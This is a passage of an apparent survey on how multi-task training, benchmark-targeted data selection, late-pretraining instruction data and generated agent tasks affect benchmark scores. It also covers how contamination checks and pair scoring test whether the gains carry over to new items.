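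How the tasks were mixed made a large difference for T5. In a 220-million-parameter version, the ordinary method of pretraining and then fine-tuning on each task scored 83.3 on GLUE. Equal mixing scored 76.1, the best cap scored 81.7, and a temperature of 2 scored 81.9. Raffel and colleagues discuss one danger of such mixtures, negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a model worse at another. Fine-tuning on each target task after the mixed training brought the GLUE score back to 83.1, so it can recover much of what a poor mixture loses.

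Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020), in *UnifiedQA*, used equal mixing with more success. They trained the 11-billion-parameter T5 on eight question-answering datasets in four formats: copying a phrase from a passage, answering freely, choosing an option, and answering yes or no. At their settings, the model would have gone through the 1,400 examples in MCTest, the smallest reading test, more than 60 times without finishing one pass through the largest dataset. It still nearly matched T5 models of the same size that were each trained on one dataset. Khashabi and colleagues credit the similarity of the tasks, since earlier mixtures had combined question answering with translation and summarising. But their model was also 50 times larger than the one in the T5 mixing tests, which may have helped it learn several tasks at once.

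### What the extra tasks added on WinoGrande

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *TTTTTackling WinoGrande Schemas*, fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter T5 on WinoGrande alone. They put each option into the blank and trained the model to output "entailment" for the right one and "contradiction" for the wrong one. The model scored 84.6%, and they acknowledged that its size alone might explain the gain over RoBERTa. They lacked the computing power to try the 11-billion-parameter version, but Khashabi and colleagues later tried it as a comparison for UnifiedQA.

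The table gives accuracy on the WinoGrande test set for different numbers of WinoGrande training examples. The UNICORN score comes from the 2022 history by Kocijan and colleagues.

| Model | Tasks before WinoGrande | 160 | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 | 40,938 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 3 billion | none added | 68.3% | 70.5% | 77.6% | 82.4% | 84.6% |
| T5, 11 billion | none added | 75.6% | 79.8% | 86.4% | 90.3% | 90.2% |
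| UnifiedQA, 11 billion | eight question-answering datasets | 78.8% | 83.4% | 86.9% | 88.5% | 89.4% |
| UNICORN, 11 billion | five commonsense tasks | – | – | – | – | 91.3% |

With the full training set, UnifiedQA scored 89.4% and the larger T5 scored 90.2% without the extra tasks, so those tasks did not help UnifiedQA and may have hurt slightly. Comparing UnifiedQA with the smaller T5, which scored 84.6%, would make them look valuable. UNICORN scored 1.1 points higher than the larger T5, a difference of about 19 of the 1,767 test items. A score near 90% on that many items has a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way, so UNICORN's advantage is uncertain.

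With 160 or 640 WinoGrande examples, UnifiedQA scored more than three points higher than a T5 model of the same size. This advantage helps in the public WinoGrande ranking, which uses the area under the curve of accuracy against training-set size. UnifiedQA scored 85.7 by that measure and T5 scored 84.8, although T5 was more accurate with the full training set. UNICORN's often-quoted 86.6% on WinoGrande is also an area under this curve, so it should not be compared with another model's accuracy.

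Even when developers add no other tasks to fine-tuning, the standard T5 has already trained on some, because its pretraining included GLUE and SuperGLUE. Liu and colleagues explain in their comparison of Winograd formats that SuperGLUE's Winograd training set includes items from WSC273. T5 had therefore trained on Winograd problems before anyone fine-tuned it on WinoGrande, and WSC273 is not a clean test of T5 or of models built on it. Any dataset in a training mixture may overlap with a test, so the developer has to check every one.

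### UNICORN and the cost-equivalent curve

*UNICORN on RAINBOW* (Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021) compared the three procedures much more widely. RAINBOW is a group of six multiple-choice commonsense benchmarks: WinoGrande, HellaSwag, PIQA, αNLI (choosing the middle of a short story), CosmosQA (questions about everyday narratives) and SocialIQA (questions about social situations). Each task in turn was the target, and the other five were the related tasks. The scores below are for a 770-million-parameter T5 on the development items.

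| Training | αNLI | CosmosQA | HellaSwag | PIQA | SocialIQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 77.8% | 81.9% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 73.8% | 77.0% |
| All six together | 78.4% | 81.1% | 81.3% | 80.7% | 74.8% | 72.1% |
| All six, then target | 79.2% | 82.6% | 83.1% | 82.2% | 75.2% | 78.2% |
| Other five, then target | 79.5% | 83.2% | 83.0% | 82.2% | 75.5% | 78.7% |

Training on all the tasks at once lowered three of the six scores, and WinoGrande's fell by almost five points. Both procedures that ended with training on the target task alone beat the baseline on every task, though by no more than two points. These gains may be slightly too high, because Lourie and colleagues report the best development score among several settings, and they tried more settings for the runs with extra tasks, where the mixing rule could also vary.

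Training on the other five tasks first is the most accurate procedure on most tasks, but it also requires the most computation when a developer has several targets. Each target needs its own first stage, because that stage must exclude the target's data. With 25,000 updates per stage, six targets would need 300,000 updates, compared with 175,000 if they shared a first stage. For UNICORN, Lourie and colleagues mostly used a shared first stage. They made an exception for WinoGrande because its ranking also includes models trained on as few as 160 examples, and a shared first stage would already have included the full WinoGrande training set.

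To show how the benefit changes with the amount of data, Lourie and colleagues introduced the cost-equivalent curve. Let f(n) be the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning with n target examples, and h(n) the accuracy of the new method with n target examples. The curve is

g(n) = h⁻¹(f(n))

Each point on the curve pairs n, the number of target examples used in ordinary fine-tuning, with g(n), the number the new method needs to reach the same accuracy. If g(n) is smaller than n, the extra tasks save data. On CommonsenseQA, a general-knowledge test with five options per question, ordinary fine-tuning used about 10,000 examples to reach an accuracy that multi-task training with RAINBOW reached with about 5,000. With GLUE as the source of extra tasks, the model needed more than 10,000.

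The calculation assumes that accuracy always rises with more data. Real scores fluctuate, so Lourie and colleagues first fitted smoothed curves that never fall. On WinoGrande and HellaSwag, training on all six tasks together needed fewer examples than ordinary fine-tuning when the target dataset was small, but more when it was large. This helps explain why earlier studies of multi-task training disagreed, since their conclusions would depend on how much of the target dataset they used.

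On CommonsenseQA, training on related tasks also saved more examples for larger models than for smaller ones. But the curve counts only target examples, not the related data, although PIQA and SocialIQA alone contribute about 50,000 training examples. The curve is therefore more useful to a developer who can download the related datasets than to one who would have to pay people to write them.

### When related tasks help and when they hurt

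Extra tasks are most useful when the target has little training data, as with RTE and the smaller WinoGrande training sets. They are riskier when the target needs a different skill from the extra tasks. The GLUE task CoLA involves judging whether a sentence is grammatical. All four intermediate tasks that Phang and colleagues tried lowered BERT's CoLA score, from 62.1 to between 52.4 and 59.8, on a scale where chance is zero.

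The effect also depends on the model. One of the four tasks was to detect sentences with swapped words. Training on this task before RTE lowered BERT's RTE accuracy from 70.0% to 59.6% but raised GPT's from 58.1% to 66.1%. Phang and colleagues suggest that GPT benefited from practice at classifying sentences, which BERT had already received in pretraining.

Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020) tested RoBERTa on 110 pairs of intermediate and target tasks to find a general rule, in *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*. Intermediate tasks that require complex inference, such as CosmosQA and HellaSwag, tended to work best. The researchers also used 25 probing tasks, which are small tests of particular skills, to find out what the intermediate training had changed, but they could not identify specific skills behind the gains. Models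 that did well on the target tasks also tended to do well on the two probes most like RoBERTa's pretraining. Some intermediate tasks may therefore seem unhelpful because training on them makes the model forget what it learned in pretraining.

Training data on the right subject may not help if its format differs too much from the benchmark's. Lourie and colleagues added training on two commonsense knowledge graphs, databases of linked facts such as "water is found in rivers". Performance clearly improved only on SocialIQA, whose creators had used one of the graphs to write the questions. Completing database entries may be too different from choosing between answers for the knowledge to carry over.

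The size of a dataset is not a reliable guide to how much it helps with other tasks either. Khashabi and colleagues found that RACE, a collection of English exams with 87,000 training questions, and OpenBookQA, a science test with about 4,000, helped with other question formats by similar amounts. In *ExT5*, Aribandi, Tay and colleagues (2021) studied task selection on a larger scale, with 107 tasks, and concluded that picking an ideal set by hand is not straightforward. They mixed all 107 into T5's pretraining alongside ordinary text, and the resulting model beat strong T5 baselines even on several tasks outside the mixture. For a developer with enough computing power, including many tasks may be easier than working out which ones to include.

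### Instruction tuning and "zero-shot" scores

Training on many tasks also lets a model attempt new ones. T5 needed a label at the start of each input to identify the task. UnifiedQA dropped the labels and inferred the format from the question. In 2021 Google trained FLAN, and the BigScience research collaboration trained T0, on tasks rewritten as instructions in ordinary language, a form of multi-task training called instruction tuning. FLAN's mixture had more than 60 datasets, and by 2022 Google had expanded it to about 1,800 tasks.

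Instruction tuning made "zero-shot" ambiguous. GPT-3 took its zero-shot tests without any fine-tuning. An instruction-tuned model can also answer without examples in the prompt, but it may have trained on thousands of similar questions. The FLAN paper sorted its datasets into groups and left the whole group being tested out of training. DPR, WinoGrande and WSC273 were in one group, so the version of FLAN tested on WSC273 had trained on none of them. T0 was also trained without pronoun tasks, but its sister model T0++ trained on SuperGLUE's Winograd task. A Winograd item is therefore a new kind of task for T0 but not for T0++, even if both models get the same prompt.

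Leaving out only the test's own dataset is much less strict. Khashabi and colleagues tested UnifiedQA on 12 datasets that it had not trained on. One was NP-BoolQ, made by rewording questions from BoolQ, a yes-or-no dataset in UnifiedQA's training mixture. UnifiedQA scored 81.3%, above the previous record of 78.4% by a model that had trained on NP-BoolQ. A version of UnifiedQA trained only on multiple-choice questions scored 2.6%. Always answering "yes" would score far higher, so this version must usually have failed to answer yes or no at all, and its score is almost no evidence of whether it understood the questions.

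A model can score higher on a new task when the answer words are ones it learned in earlier training. The 3-billion-parameter T5 had already learned to answer MNLI with words including "entailment" and "contradiction". Without fine-tuning on WinoGrande, it scored 60.8% on the development items when Lin and colleagues compared its probabilities for those two words, and 56.6% when they used "true" and "false".

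Training on more answer formats can also lower a zero-shot score. On 312 yes-or-no questions from MultiRC, a reading test, the version of UnifiedQA trained only on yes-or-no questions scored 91.7%, while the full model scored 59.9%. The full model may have answered some questions with a phrase from the passage, as other parts of its training had taught it to. To interpret a zero-shot score, a reader needs to know which tasks and answer formats the model trained on. This applies to base models too, since some developers now put instruction data into pretraining.

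### Mixtures in reinforcement learning

Similar questions arise again in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward. For maths and code, a program can often check the answer and assign the reward. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) observed that most of this work had focused on one subject at a time. More recent experiments mix subjects, and *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) cites two earlier projects that found training on maths alone insufficient for general reasoning.

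*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports experiments with six domains. Scores in maths, code and science improved considerably after training on other domains, while scores on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly with training on their own data. Training on other subjects readily improved scores on easier maths and coding tests, but helped little or not at all on the hardest tasks, such as the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. This is possibly because the easier tests mostly require better use of skills the model already has, which practice in another subject can encourage. Training on an even mixture of all six domains matched or beat training on a single domain.

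Developers can also train a separate model for each domain and then combine their weights. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared this with training one model on a mix of five domains. The mixed run performed about as well with 58.3% of the compute. There was little interference between tasks, and training on one reasoning-heavy domain helped with the others. The merged models were better at checking the steps of a solution, a difference that would not show up if a developer measured only final answers.

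Some systems now adjust the mixture of tasks during training. *Transferability for General Reasoning* describes one, Omni-Thinker, that changes how often it samples each task based on how training on that task affects accuracy on held-out questions from other tasks. A list of datasets doesn't fully describe how such a model was trained, because the amount of training on each task depends on results during the run.

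## Putting benchmark-like data into pretraining and reinforcement learning

Until about 2021, developers mostly used benchmark-like data to fine-tune pretrained models. They now use it throughout training. Benchmarks influence which web pages go into pretraining, and developers often add question-and-answer text near the end of that stage. They then train agents, models that work through a task by issuing commands and reading the results, on thousands of generated tasks. Comparing a model's scores before and after fine-tuning can therefore miss much of the effect of benchmark-like data.

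### Selecting web pages that resemble benchmark items

Web crawls supply trillions of tokens, and developers discard most of them, so they need a way to recognise good documents. Researchers usually try a filter, train a model on what it keeps, check the benchmark scores and adjust the filter. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Apple, 2025) describes a more direct method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), which selects documents by their resemblance to benchmark examples.

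BETR starts with training examples from the target benchmarks and a sample of 10 million web documents, less than 0.1% of the pool. It converts each example and document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content.

BETR then ranks the sampled documents by their similarity to each benchmark example in turn. If rᵢⱼ is the rank of document j for example i, the document's score is

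Sⱼ = maxᵢ v(rᵢⱼ)

where v gives a higher value to a better rank. Only a document's best rank matters. Suppose document A ranks 5th for one example but 900,000th and 2,000,000th for two others, while document B ranks 1,000th for all three. A gets the higher score because it matches one example very well. The Apple researchers also tried rewarding average relevance, which would favour B. Models trained on documents selected that way averaged 58.2% on the target benchmarks, compared with 62.2% for the best-rank method.

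Comparing billions of documents with every example would take too much computing, so BETR trains a small, fast text classifier to tell the top 10% of the sample from the rest. The classifier then scores every document in the full pool, and BETR keeps the highest-scoring ones until they make up 10% of the tokens. These documents are mostly texts related to the benchmark questions rather than copies of them. Even top-ranked documents have a similarity of only about 0.5 to the example they match best, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

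The Apple researchers trained more than 500 models to measure the effect. They targeted ten common benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. BETR matched the accuracy of the best existing filters with 35% to 55% of the computation, and matched the accuracy of unfiltered data with about 21%.

The table gives average scores for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from the same pool. It includes 39 benchmarks that do not overlap with the ten.

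| How the documents were selected | Ten common benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| BETR, targeting the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR, targeting the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| Best existing filter for this pool | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Compared with the existing filter, targeting the ten benchmarks raised scores on them by 1.7 points but lowered scores on the other 39 by 2.1, even though the ten cover facts, language and common sense. Targeting the 39 instead left scores on the ten level with the existing filter's. The variety of targets seems to matter, since in a smaller experiment scores on the ten did not improve as the number of targets grew from one to five, but rose steadily after that.

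Targeting a single benchmark had a stronger effect. In smaller training runs, models scored 72.2% on WinoGrande when BETR targeted it alone and 71.0% when it targeted all ten benchmarks. The models targeted at WinoGrande alone scored 27.7% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from random guessing, while those targeted at all ten scored 48.9%.

WinoGrande also benefited less than most benchmarks from the full ten-benchmark version. A model trained without filtering needed 10.4 times as much computation to match BETR on ARC-Easy, a school science test, but only 1.8 times as much on WinoGrande. The researchers suggest that facts are concentrated in particular documents, which a filter can find, while models learn the skills needed for tests like WinoGrande from text in general.

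Larger models did best with lighter filtering. If C is the number of computing operations in training, the researchers estimate the best percentage of tokens to keep as

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

Ten times as much computation therefore raises the best percentage by a factor of about 1.8. For the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations that Meta budgeted for its largest Llama 3 model, the formula gives 99%, or almost no filtering. That budget is far beyond the scales the researchers tested, and they warn that a different formula may fit better there.

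### Filters and mixtures guided by benchmark results

A filter can favour benchmark-like text without using any benchmark examples. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They then used the classifier to keep the 10% of web documents most like the good examples.

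With these examples, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.0 on 22 tasks, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. With more conventional examples, drawn from Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, the average was 37.5. The existing filter in the table above uses these conventional examples.

Li, Fang and colleagues also checked whether leaked test items explained their results. They removed training text that matched MMLU and HellaSwag questions and answers, then trained again. The MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7% and the HellaSwag score from 77.9% to 78.4%, so memorised answers probably contributed little. But they had chosen their training data filter by comparing benchmark results, which is an example of training on the test task.

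Developers choose the proportions of different kinds of text in a similar way. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained several small models on each candidate mixture and used them to predict how a large model trained on that mixture would perform. It then trained a larger model on the most promising mixture and tested it on key benchmarks. The final mixture was about 50% general knowledge, 25% maths and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English.

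### Question-and-answer data late in pretraining

Many developers save their most useful data for the end of pretraining. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a separate stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning. The developer changes the data and usually lowers the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model's weights. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), for example, describes switching the OLMo 2 models to data mixtures for particular subjects while the learning rate falls steadily to zero.

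Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, measured the effect of adding instruction data late in pretraining. At Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, they trained two versions of a 1.9-billion-parameter model on 2.8 trillion tokens each. One version's data was all natural text, while the other's included instruction data in the last 400 billion tokens.

| Benchmark | Natural text only | With instruction data |
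|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.2% | 52.5% |
| HellaSwag | 62.6% | 80.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 42.0% | 65.2% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 12.6% | 28.2% |
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | 12.2% | 18.9% |

Across six multiple-choice tests, the average rose from 50.6 for the natural-text version to 64.9 for the version with instruction data. The first score is about level with Meta's Llama 2 7B (50.8), and the second is higher than Llama 2 13B (57.5). Both versions are base models by the usual definition, so a reader who didn't know about the instruction data might credit the difference to a better design.

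Part of the increase may come from the answer format. For HellaSwag and ARC, Li, Zhang and colleagues scored each model both by the probability of the full answer and by the probability of its letter, and reported the higher result. A model that has practised answering with letters could score higher on the second method without knowing more science. GSM8K and HumanEval require the model to write its own answer, so practice at choosing letters can't explain the gains there.

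Meta found that the effect of such data depended on model size. In one experiment, it added the training sets of GSM8K and of MATH, a set of competition problems, at the end of pretraining. This improved the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but the gains for the 405-billion-parameter model were negligible. Meta concluded that the larger model could already reason well enough without examples from those benchmarks. It left common benchmark training sets out of this stage when it trained the released models.

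*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) offers another explanation. According to the paper, the final phase for the 405-billion-parameter model covered only 40 million tokens. At 16 million tokens per update, that is two or three updates, and the learning rate was already close to zero. The model would have retained little from any data at that point. If this is right, the experiment doesn't show that benchmark training data is useless to large models. Repeating it with a longer final phase would help decide between the two explanations.

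A large model can still gain from changes at this stage. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports scores for a 72-billion-parameter model before and after a final phase of about 14 billion tokens, roughly 1% of its pretraining. MMLU rose from 62.5% to 67.1%, while HellaSwag fell from 81.4% to 80.6% and WinoGrande barely changed. Reporting only MMLU would overstate the model's general improvement.

### Generating tasks for agents

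Agents need different practice material. In Terminal-Bench, a widely used test, agents complete jobs such as repairing a program or processing data through a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. Training on the test's own tasks would be unacceptable, and version 2.0 has only 89 of them, far too few to train on anyway, so researchers use language models to generate similar ones.

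A generated task usually comes with an isolated copy of a computer system, where the agent can work without damaging anything else. The agent gets written instructions but does not see the reference solution or the verifier, a program that tests the finished work. In reinforcement learning, the verifier assigns the reward.

The verifier determines what the agent can learn from an attempt. *T1* (2026) describes training on about 15,000 tasks. In one, the agent searches hundreds of versions of a program for the change that introduced a fault, then repairs the fault. The verifier reports the result of each check separately. If there are ten checks, training can distinguish an attempt that passes seven from one that passes none, whereas a pass-or-fail verifier would fail both.

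*Tmax* (2026) generates its tasks by combining features from several lists and adding descriptions of imaginary users for variety. Google's Gemini 3 Pro writes each task, and a language model then judges whether it is correct. The researchers kept the tasks that passed and those they could repair, 13,565 in all. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) builds new tasks from 639 checked ones. Each round's accepted tasks become starting points for the next, and the collection grew to 37,484 tasks. The tasks for *T1* come from this collection.

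*Endless Terminals* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning on generated tasks, three small models' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 0.0% to 2.2%, from 2.2% to 3.4%, and from 1.1% to 6.7%. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so these gains correspond to two, one and five more successes. The last gain is encouraging, but the other two are too small to show much.

### A worked case: 1,535 terminal tasks

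In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) built TerminalHorizon, a system for producing longer tasks. They used the tasks for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded attempts, rather than for reinforcement learning. Tasks are built and checked in much the same way for both.

One language-model agent chooses an area of professional work, another researches it in documentation, program code and reports of real problems, and a third builds a task. Before the system accepts the task, a separate agent attempts it, having seen only the public instructions and the working environment. A review then checks whether that agent had to do the intended work.

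This check can reveal a flaw even when the agent succeeds. In a task about calibrating radio telescope data, the supplied tools included programs that did the main calculation, so the agent passed just by running them. After the system removed those programs, the next agent had to write its own calculation, notice that the errors were too large and correct its approach.

The system also extends accepted tasks. In one, the agent originally had to transfer a photo library from one program to another. In the next version, people had edited both copies since the last transfer, so a photo that once had five stars might now have four in one copy and three in the other. The agent had to work out which changes to keep.

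The system produced 1,535 tasks in this way. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the "teacher" model, attempted each one twice. Zou and colleagues kept 2,852 of these attempts, including some failures in which the model diagnosed problems or recovered from mistakes. Attempts averaged 52.8 rounds of commands and responses, compared with 9.7 when the same teacher attempted a sample of tasks from *Tmax* and 3.9 for a sample from *Endless Terminals*.

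They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on the 2,852 attempts. Its scores rose on all 12 benchmarks they tested, some of which appear below.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.8% | 60.7% |
| AutomationBench (business tasks, all checks passed) | 5.5% | 17.2% |
| VitaBench (deliveries, shops and travel) | 20.5% | 31.8% |
| τ²-bench Retail (customer service) | 84.9% | 87.5% |
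| AIME 2025 (30 competition maths problems) | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| GSM8K | 96.3% | 97.3% |

The gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is about 12 of its 89 tasks, averaged over three runs. The reported gain on version 2.0 is slightly larger, at 14.2 points, but its "before" score comes from Alibaba's published results, so the test conditions may have differed. The gain on AIME 2025 is only two problems.

The gain did not shrink as the models got larger in this case. Two larger Qwen models, with 35 billion and 122 billion parameters, improved by 13.1 and 15.0 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Long practical tasks may leave more room for improvement than the school maths problems Meta used.

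TerminalHorizon also needed relatively little data. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, its 27-billion-parameter model scored 55.8%, while another fine-tuned version of the same base model scored 52.8% after training on about 32,000 attempts. The difference is less than three tasks, so it shows that training on the small dataset can produce competitive scores, but not that the small dataset is better. The gains also combine the effects of the tasks and of imitating DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's attempts at an equal number of ordinary terminal tasks would help separate the two.

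### Finding and removing test items

Developers who collect or generate this much data need to check it for contamination. The most common method is exact matching, which means searching for a run of words that appears in both a training document and a test item. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3, and *Tmax* uses the same length to compare its tasks with Terminal-Bench.

Exact matching is fast, but it can miss text that has been changed slightly. A 25-word question contains 13 runs of 13 words, and all of them include the middle word, so replacing that word alone leaves no 13-word match.

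In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed how serious this can be by training models on reworded test items. They had a language model such as GPT-4 reword every item, checked each version with a matching program, and tried again if the program detected the overlap.

| Benchmark | Model | Original score | After training on reworded items |
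|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

The matching program found none of the reworded items. It also missed items translated into Chinese, and the same Llama model scored 80.9% on the English MMLU test after training on them. These are extreme cases because the models trained on a version of the whole test and went through the MMLU items 16 times. A few reworded items among trillions of tokens would have a much smaller effect.

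Near-duplicate search allows for some differences in wording. One measure, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of short word sequences that two texts share by the number of distinct sequences across the two texts. Another approach compares embeddings, which can recognise a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. With either approach, it is hard to decide how similar two texts must be to count as duplicates. Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 might work for MMLU's abstract algebra questions but would miss reworded sociology questions. A threshold of 0.4 would wrongly flag many algebra questions that resemble one another.

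Their solution adds a semantic check. For each test item, an embedding search finds the most similar training examples, and a strong language model then judges whether any of them is really the same question. In trials on reworded and translated items from three MMLU subjects, this method scored at least 0.94 and matching runs of ten words scored 0, where 1 means no missed items and no false alarms.

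On real datasets, the semantic check found reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of programming examples generated by an OpenAI model. This can happen without anyone deliberately copying the test. The check also found 79 reworded test problems in MATH's own training set. For example, the test question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" appears in the training set as "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?"

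It isn't always clear what counts as contamination. GSM8K, for example, includes training and test problems that tell the same story about ages with different names and numbers. A model that memorized the training problem could reuse its method on the test problem, though not its answer. Yang and colleagues left open whether such pairs count as contamination.

Zou and colleagues used all three kinds of check to compare their 1,535 tasks with 3,251 items from the 12 benchmarks, about 5 million pairs in all. No pair shared a run of 13 words, and the highest Jaccard similarity was 0.006. They then used a language model to compare the full text of the 190 most suspicious pairs, and it classified none as a copy or close paraphrase.

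This check is more thorough than most developers report, but it has two gaps. The 190 pairs came from searches based on shared words and symbols rather than embeddings, so a heavily reworded task might never have reached the language model. The check also covered only the public task descriptions, so it would not have found a benchmark's files or tests reused under new instructions.

### Why a clean dataset can still favour the benchmark

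Even a perfect contamination check removes only the test items and close copies of them. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) compared two versions of GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019. One had extra pretraining on a dataset's test items, and the other on the same number of other items from that dataset. The researchers then fine-tuned both on the dataset's training set. In summarisation tests, the two versions performed about equally well in most cases.

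Models that practiced on similar items therefore often gained little more from seeing the actual test items in pretraining. Fine-tuning directly on the test items raised scores well above the rest, so they still need to be removed from training data. But a model trained without them can keep most of the advantage it gets from data its developers chose to resemble the test.

TerminalHorizon has an advantage of this sort. The teacher recorded its attempts through Terminus 2, a program that passes commands and results between a model and the terminal, and Zou and colleagues ran Terminal-Bench with the same program. Their model had therefore practised using the test's commands and response format as well as doing similar work. It also improved on AutomationBench, which uses different tools, so familiarity with Terminus 2 can't explain all the gains. Comparing the task descriptions can't show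 how much of the 13.85-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 came from that familiarity.

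## Testing whether a gain carries over to new items and real work

Researchers can test more directly whether a gain carries over by changing how they score the items, rewording them, writing new ones, keeping the test secret, or replacing it with tasks from real work. Which of these tests a gain has to pass depends on what the model's developer wants to claim.

### The dispute over training for a test

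The Winograd Schema Challenge was intended for programs whose developers claimed to have solved pronoun resolution in general, so its creators saw no point in training for it. Kocijan and colleagues explain that a training set of ordinary pronouns would have suited this purpose.

Besides predicting brute-force tricks in 2011, Hofstadter objected that the Winograd sentence was one type of example among thousands, and he thought it misleading to treat it as the crux of language understanding. He also feared the challenge would be counterproductive, because few of the engineers it attracted would go on to the larger problem.

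Others had similar doubts. In 2012 Craig Boutilier asked the researchers who proposed the challenge whether success alone would convince them that a program was intelligent. In 2013 Charles Ortiz and others suggested that programs be required to explain their answers. When researchers later built datasets with explanations, models that chose the right answer often could not pick the right explanation for it.

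The reply to Hofstadter is that a model that has learned to do a task has a real ability. A company that wants software to resolve pronouns in contracts has little reason to care whether the model learned this from general text or from 40,000 practice sentences, as long as it works on the next contract. On this view, a gain is suspect only if it disappears when the items change. Both sides may be right, because a gain can persist on new items of the same kind and still disappear on a different kind of problem.

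### Solving both sentences of a pair

A model that understands how the two sentences of a Winograd schema differ should get both right. Ordinary accuracy gives half credit for getting one. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, proposed giving credit only for complete pairs. Guessing then earns 25% instead of 50%. The same rule works for any group of closely related items, if the group as a whole gets the score of its worst item:

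group score = min(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

where f(x) is the score on a single item.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to RoBERTa after fine-tuning it on WinoGrande, using only test sentences that had a twin. They also tested it on two kinds of damaged sentences. The first leaves out both candidates, so the trophy sentence becomes "doesn't fit into because it is too large", but the model still has to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. The second keeps only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". People could not solve these sentences properly, so a score above chance suggests that the wording gives the answer away.

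| Test sentences | Single sentences | Pairs | Pairs, candidates removed | Pairs, pronoun part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Winograd collection | 89.7% | 79.4% | 40.4% | 33.9% |
| The same, without 37 associative sentences | 89.5% | 79.1% | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| WinoGrande development set | 71.5% | 58.5% | 31.1% | 22.3% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

If RoBERTa's mistakes fell at random, it would solve about 80% of the pairs, since 0.897 × 0.897 is 0.80, so the drop from 89.7% to 79.4% alone isn't evidence of shortcuts. The pair score is more useful for showing how the model fails. The 136 original pairs contain 272 sentences, and RoBERTa got 244 sentences and 108 complete pairs right. The other 28 pairs therefore contain 28 correct sentences, one in each. RoBERTa must have given the same answer to both sentences in these pairs, as if the changed word made no difference. On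 WinoGrande it did this in 74 of 284 pairs, and it got both sentences wrong in another 44.

The damaged sentences are better evidence of accidental clues. RoBERTa solved 40% of the original pairs without seeing the candidates in the text, and it still beat chance after Elazar and colleagues left out the 37 sentences that Trichelair and colleagues had marked as associative. Scores on damaged WinoGrande sentences are closer to chance, presumably because of the AfLite filter. Some successes may come from memory. RoBERTa solved both damaged versions of the trophy pair, which is probably the most quoted example in the field, and may have learned the answers from the web.

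Pair scoring also changes which items count. RoBERTa scored 78.3% on all 1,267 WinoGrande development sentences but 71.5% on the 568 that have a twin. It therefore scored about 84% on the other 699, so the sentences without twins were easier for it.

### Removing the task training

Elazar and colleagues also tested models before any training on Winograd-like sentences. They replaced the pronoun with the correct answer and hid the word that differs between the twin sentences. For example, the model chooses between "large" and "small" to complete "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too ___". They kept only schemas where both words are single tokens, so that the number of blanks could not influence the choice.

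The table shows the percentage of pairs that the largest version of each model solved without fine-tuning. ALBERT is another model derived from BERT.

| Model | Original Winograd collection | The same, without associative sentences | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 23.9% | 21.9% | 12.5% |
| RoBERTa | 47.8% | 42.5% | 12.5% |
| ALBERT | 57.6% | 54.8% | 20.8% |

No model reached 25% on WinoGrande, the score expected from guessing. Elazar and colleagues concluded that the models had little commonsense ability before fine-tuning and that most of the progress on Winograd schemas came from training on similar sentences.

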